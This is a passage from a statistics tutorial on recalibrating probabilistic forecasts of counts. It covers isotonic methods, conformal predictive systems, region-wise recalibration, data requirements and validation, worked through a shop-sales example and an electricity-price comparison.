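and a = b = 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. Gneiting and Ranjan studied this transformation mainly for combining several forecasts, but they note that it can also adjust a single one. The analyst can choose a and b to give the past outcomes the highest total log probability, computed from differences of F*, which takes account of the steps automatically.

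In the running example, a = 0.11 and b = 0.33 work fairly well. The probability of no sales rises from 0.670 to 0.802, and that of four or more from 0.0008 to 0.025, close to the true 0.803 and 0.026. The fit is worse further into the tail, where the transformed forecast predicts eight or more sales about once in 1,600 days, but they occur about once in 300.

The transformation always produces a valid distribution, but it guarantees calibration only if the true T has this shape. Gneiting and Ranjan show that their beta-transformed combinations are "flexibly dispersive", which means roughly that some choice of parameters gives the PIT values the variance of a uniform distribution, although the histogram of those values may still not be flat.

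### Recalibrating one threshold at a time

Whether a count is k or fewer is a yes-or-no event, so its forecast probability, F(k), is simpler to recalibrate. For each k, the analyst fits a reliability curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm and uses it to correct future values of F(k).

Each curve is calibrated by construction on the data used to fit it. For new data, *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) settled an open question by proving that the expected calibration error of the corrected probabilities is controlled as the sample grows, provided the analyst fits the curve to data not used for the model. This error is the average gap between a forecast probability and the frequency of the event among cases with that probability. The result applies to one k at a time.

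The separately corrected probabilities may not fit together. Suppose the calibration data contain only two cases:

| Case | F(0) | F(1) | Observed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

For "no sales", case B has the lower forecast probability, but the event happened only in case B. The algorithm therefore merges the two cases and gives both a probability of 0.5. For "one or fewer", case A has the lower probability and the event did not happen there, so the algorithm gives A a probability of 0 and B a probability of 1. Case A now has a 50 percent chance of no sales but a 0 percent chance of one or fewer, which is impossible.

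To restore the order, the analyst can average neighbouring values where they decrease, which gives case A 0.25 for both events, or sort the values from lowest to highest. Both methods give a valid distribution, but the separate events are no longer exactly calibrated. The violations are usually smaller in larger samples. They can't occur if the forecasts rank in the same order for every k, as with Poisson forecasts that differ only in their mean.

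Resin examined the equivalent step for image classifiers, where class probabilities corrected separately by isotonic regression don't add up to one. Isotonic regression alone lowered the overall score from 0.781 to 0.779, where lower is better. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one and interpolating between the regression's blocks lowered it to 0.764, the best score of all the methods compared. Restoring a valid distribution therefore improved these forecasts, even though the probabilities for each class were no longer exactly calibrated.

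### Isotonic distributional regression

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, fit all thresholds together and never produce a decreasing CDF. The analyst chooses one or more variables that should go with higher outcomes, such as the forecast mean. As in the isotonic split of the ranked probability score, the method finds the best-scoring distributions that obey an ordering rule. The rule here is that a higher value of the variable never raises the probability of k or fewer. If the variable is a single number, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm again gives the solution at each k. For a new value between two past ones, the analyst can interpolate between their CDFs.

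Henzi and colleagues prove that the fitted distributions are threshold calibrated on the data used to fit them. The same distributions are also optimal for a large family of other scores, including the pinball loss at every level, so there is no score to choose and nothing to tune. They also prove that the estimates approach the true distributions as the sample grows, provided that:

- the true distributions really do obey the ordering rule;
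- they change smoothly with the variables;
- the data cover the whole range of the variables;
- not too many cases are impossible to rank against one another, which matters only with several variables.

The ordering rule can fail in realistic cases. With the two products from the previous example, the method corrects the slower product's probability of no sales to 0.803 and leaves the faster product's at 0.368, so it avoids the main fault of a shared map. But the slower product's sales vary more. It sells four or more units on 2.6 percent of days, compared with 1.9 percent for the faster product, which violates the rule. The method therefore gives both products a 2.3 percent probability of selling four or more, which for the slower product is still much more accurate than the original 0.1 percent.

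A related method corrects only the forecast mean. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) applied isotonic regression to the means from a Poisson regression, and a test then did not reject the hypothesis that the corrected means were calibrated. In insurance, where claims are mostly due to chance, *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) shows that the number of blocks in the isotonic fit indicates how much information the model has about individual customers. Correct means are enough to set a fair average price, but correcting them does not fix a variance that is three times too small.

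### Conformal predictive systems

The guarantees above hold for large samples or for the data used in fitting. Conformal prediction gives guarantees for new cases at any sample size, without assuming that the model is right. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint distribution. This is true of independent cases from one distribution but not of sales with a trend.

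The simplest version of conformal prediction produces a set of likely outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes how to split the data, fit the model to one part, and score how poorly the model fits each outcome in the other part. For 90 percent coverage, the set contains every outcome whose score is no higher than a cutoff near the 90 percent quantile of those scores. The set has at least a 90 percent probability of containing the next outcome, no matter how poor the model is.

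A conformal predictive system produces a whole distribution. For count forecasts, the analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Compute a randomised PIT value for each of n calibration cases.
2. For the new case, draw one random number v and set u(k) = F(k − 1) + v f(k) for every count k.
3. Let N(k) be the number of calibration values below u(k), draw another random number τ between 0 and 1, and set Q(k) = [N(k) + τ]/(n + 1).

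For the observed new count Y, u(Y) is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so N(Y) is equally likely to be 0, 1, ..., or n. Adding τ makes Q(Y) exactly uniform. *Conformal calibrators* (2019) calls this property "calibrated in probability".

The first random number matters for counts. If the analyst used F(k) in place of u(k) and let τ also divide ties, Q(Y) would still be uniform. But with τ = 1 in a long record, the system would change the probabilities of no sales in the two correct Poisson forecasts to 0.519 and 0.184, the same wrong values as before. A poor distribution can satisfy the guarantee because the guarantee concerns only the value of Q at the outcome.

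Users also want a fixed list of probabilities rather than a function that depends on random draws. The analyst can get one by applying the estimated T to the ends of each step, but the exact guarantee does not hold for that list, because T may be nonlinear within a step.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting the model. *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2019) also proposes a cross-conformal version, in which every case takes a turn in the calibration set. This uses the data more efficiently, but only the split version has a proven guarantee. Conformal distributions also rise in steps. This is not a problem for counts, but *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) points out that it makes them unsuitable for methods that need smooth distributions.

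Other work describes conformal systems as sets of distributions. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (2025) explains that the set from the split version is certain to contain a calibrated forecast for the new case. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) extends the idea to isotonic methods. The analyst adds the new case to the data with each possible outcome in turn and refits, which gives one distribution per outcome. The fit that used the true outcome is calibrated. The analyst doesn't know in advance which fit that is, but with many calibration cases the fits differ little.

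### Separate corrections for zero, small and large counts

Correcting forecasts for all outcomes together can leave large errors among the outcomes that matter most. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the possible outcomes into regions and correct the forecasts for each region in two steps.

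The method first recalibrates the distribution within the region. It takes the past cases whose outcome fell there, computes each outcome's PIT value under the forecast restricted to that region, and learns a map from these values. Unlike ordinary PIT values, these are uniform within the region if the forecast is auto-calibrated.

Then they correct how much probability each region gets. If forecast i gives region g the probability Δ_i(g), the new probability is

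m_i(g) = c(g) Δ_i(g) / [c(1) Δ_i(1) + ... + c(G) Δ_i(G)],

with one constant c(g) for each of the G regions. The constants start at 1. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies each by the observed share of outcomes in its region divided by the average of m_i(g), until the two agree.

The corrected forecasts are calibrated within every region and predict each region's overall frequency correctly. This holds when the maps and constants are exact and, in practice, for the data used to estimate them. The PIT values of all cases together may still not be uniform, so Wessel and Allen also tried applying quantile recalibration afterwards.

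One comparison of the methods used ten data sets with between 768 and 45,730 cases, each divided into five regions with equal numbers of outcomes. On superconductor data, forecasts from a Bayesian linear regression had an average calibration error of 0.497 within the regions. The error was 0.502 after quantile recalibration and 0.001 after the new method. The new method had the lowest error within the regions on all ten data sets, but quantile recalibration, alone or as an added step, was mostly better for all outcomes together.

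In their second test, Wessel and Allen corrected a neural network's forecasts of hourly electricity prices in Germany in 2019 and 2020. Each week, they re-estimated the corrections using data from the previous 182 days. Prices were negative in 1.9 percent of hours between 2015 and 2020.

| Forecasts | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Continuous ranked probability score |
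|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

The original forecasts looked calibrated overall but exaggerated how far below zero prices would fall. Only the outcome-conditional method fixed this, but its overall score was about 2 percent worse.

These tests used continuous outcomes, and the method assumes continuity, although Wessel and Allen mention that randomisation could relax this assumption. The method would need several changes for counts, where natural regions would be zero, small counts such as one and two, and everything larger.

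- **Boundaries.** For a region from a up to but not including b, Wessel and Allen use the probability F(b) − F(a). For zero this would be F(1) − F(0), which is the probability of one sale. Placing the boundaries between whole numbers, at 0.5 and 2.5, avoids the error.
- **Zero.** This region contains a single count, so there is nothing to recalibrate within it, and only its total probability needs correcting.
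- **Steps.** In the other regions, the analyst should learn the maps from randomised or non-randomised PIT values. The result is again approximate if a map bends within a step.

In the running example, the three constants would be proportional to 1.20, 0.47 and 5.98, the regions' true probabilities divided by their forecast probabilities. They would give each region the right probability for that product, but if applied to a Poisson forecast with mean 1, they would raise the probability of three or more sales from 8 to 41 percent. An analyst should not use such constants for forecasts unlike those in the calibration data.

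### How much data a correction needs

The analyst should learn the correction from held-out forecasts, because a correction learned from the training data would make the forecasts too narrow. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend a separate calibration set or K-fold cross-validation, averaging the K resulting forecasts. In their experiments, they reused the training data and noticed no significant overfitting, and Wessel and Allen got similar results with training and held-out data. Reusing the training data is riskier when the model is flexible and the data are few. Leave-one-out forecasts are a good compromise in that case. For time series, the calibration cases must come before the forecasts to be corrected.

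In the running example, recalibration improves the forecast, on average, after about 17 days. For a forecast that never changes, recalibration replaces F(k) with the share of counts at or below k observed over n days. That share has variance G(k)[1 − G(k)]/n, where G is the true CDF, and summing over k gives an expected ranked probability loss of 0.350/n. The uncorrected Poisson forecast has a loss of 0.021. If the Poisson forecast had been right, the unnecessary correction would have an expected loss of 0.287/n, or 0.003 after 100 days.

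Correcting the tail takes much longer. Days with four or more sales make up 2.6 percent of the total, so it takes about 950 days to see 25 of them, and their estimated frequency still has a standard error of about 20 percent. A 182-day window contains about five such days. Wessel and Allen's window was the same length, but their data were hourly, so it held 4,368 hours and therefore dozens of negative prices. Conformal methods also have a minimum sample size, since an upper bound with 99 percent coverage is infinite with fewer than 99 calibration cases.

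Pooling similar products provides more cases but may average together different calibration errors. With a few dozen cases, repairing the model or using a recalibration map with one or two parameters is safer.

### Counts that have never occurred

Most flexible methods give zero probability to counts beyond the range of the calibration data. Isotonic distributional regression, for example, assigns probability only to counts that have already occurred. If the shop has never sold seven units in a day, the corrected forecast gives that count zero probability, and the logarithmic score is infinite the first time it happens.

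If the counts are exchangeable, the next count exceeds all n previous counts with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which is about 1 percent after 100 days. A simple remedy is to hold back that much probability from the corrected forecast. The corrected forecast then gets weight n/(n + 1), and the remaining 1/(n + 1) goes to a distribution that gives every possible count some probability.

That second distribution needs a realistic tail. If it were the original Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, after 100 days the mixture would give ten sales a probability of about one in five trillion. A negative binomial distribution fitted to the same data is a better choice.

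*Nonparametric predictive inference for discrete data via Metropolis-adjusted Dirichlet sequences* (2025) suggests spreading some of each observation's weight from the count that occurred to neighbouring counts. Days with six and eight sales then make seven plausible. This fills gaps between observed counts well, but the probability of a count far outside the observed range still depends mainly on the assumed distribution.

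### Checking the corrected forecasts

The analyst needs to test a correction on a third set of cases, used neither to fit the model nor to fit the correction. A flat PIT histogram on the calibration data is not evidence that the correction works, because the correction was fitted to make that histogram flat. With a time series, the analyst can use the weeks after the correction took effect.

The analyst should use the new cases to repeat the checks that revealed the original fault and to look for new faults. In the two-product example, the analyst would compare the forecast and observed frequencies of zero sales for each product separately. A reliability diagram for the mean would show the 40 percent overstatement that ordinary quantile recalibration caused.

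The analyst should also compare a proper score before and after the correction. If the score gets clearly worse, the correction has either added noise or removed useful differences between forecasts, and the analyst should drop it by default. An exception is when the user cares mostly about one range of outcomes. For example, an electricity trader exposed to negative prices might accept a score that is 2 percent worse overall in return for good forecasts of the hours when prices are negative.
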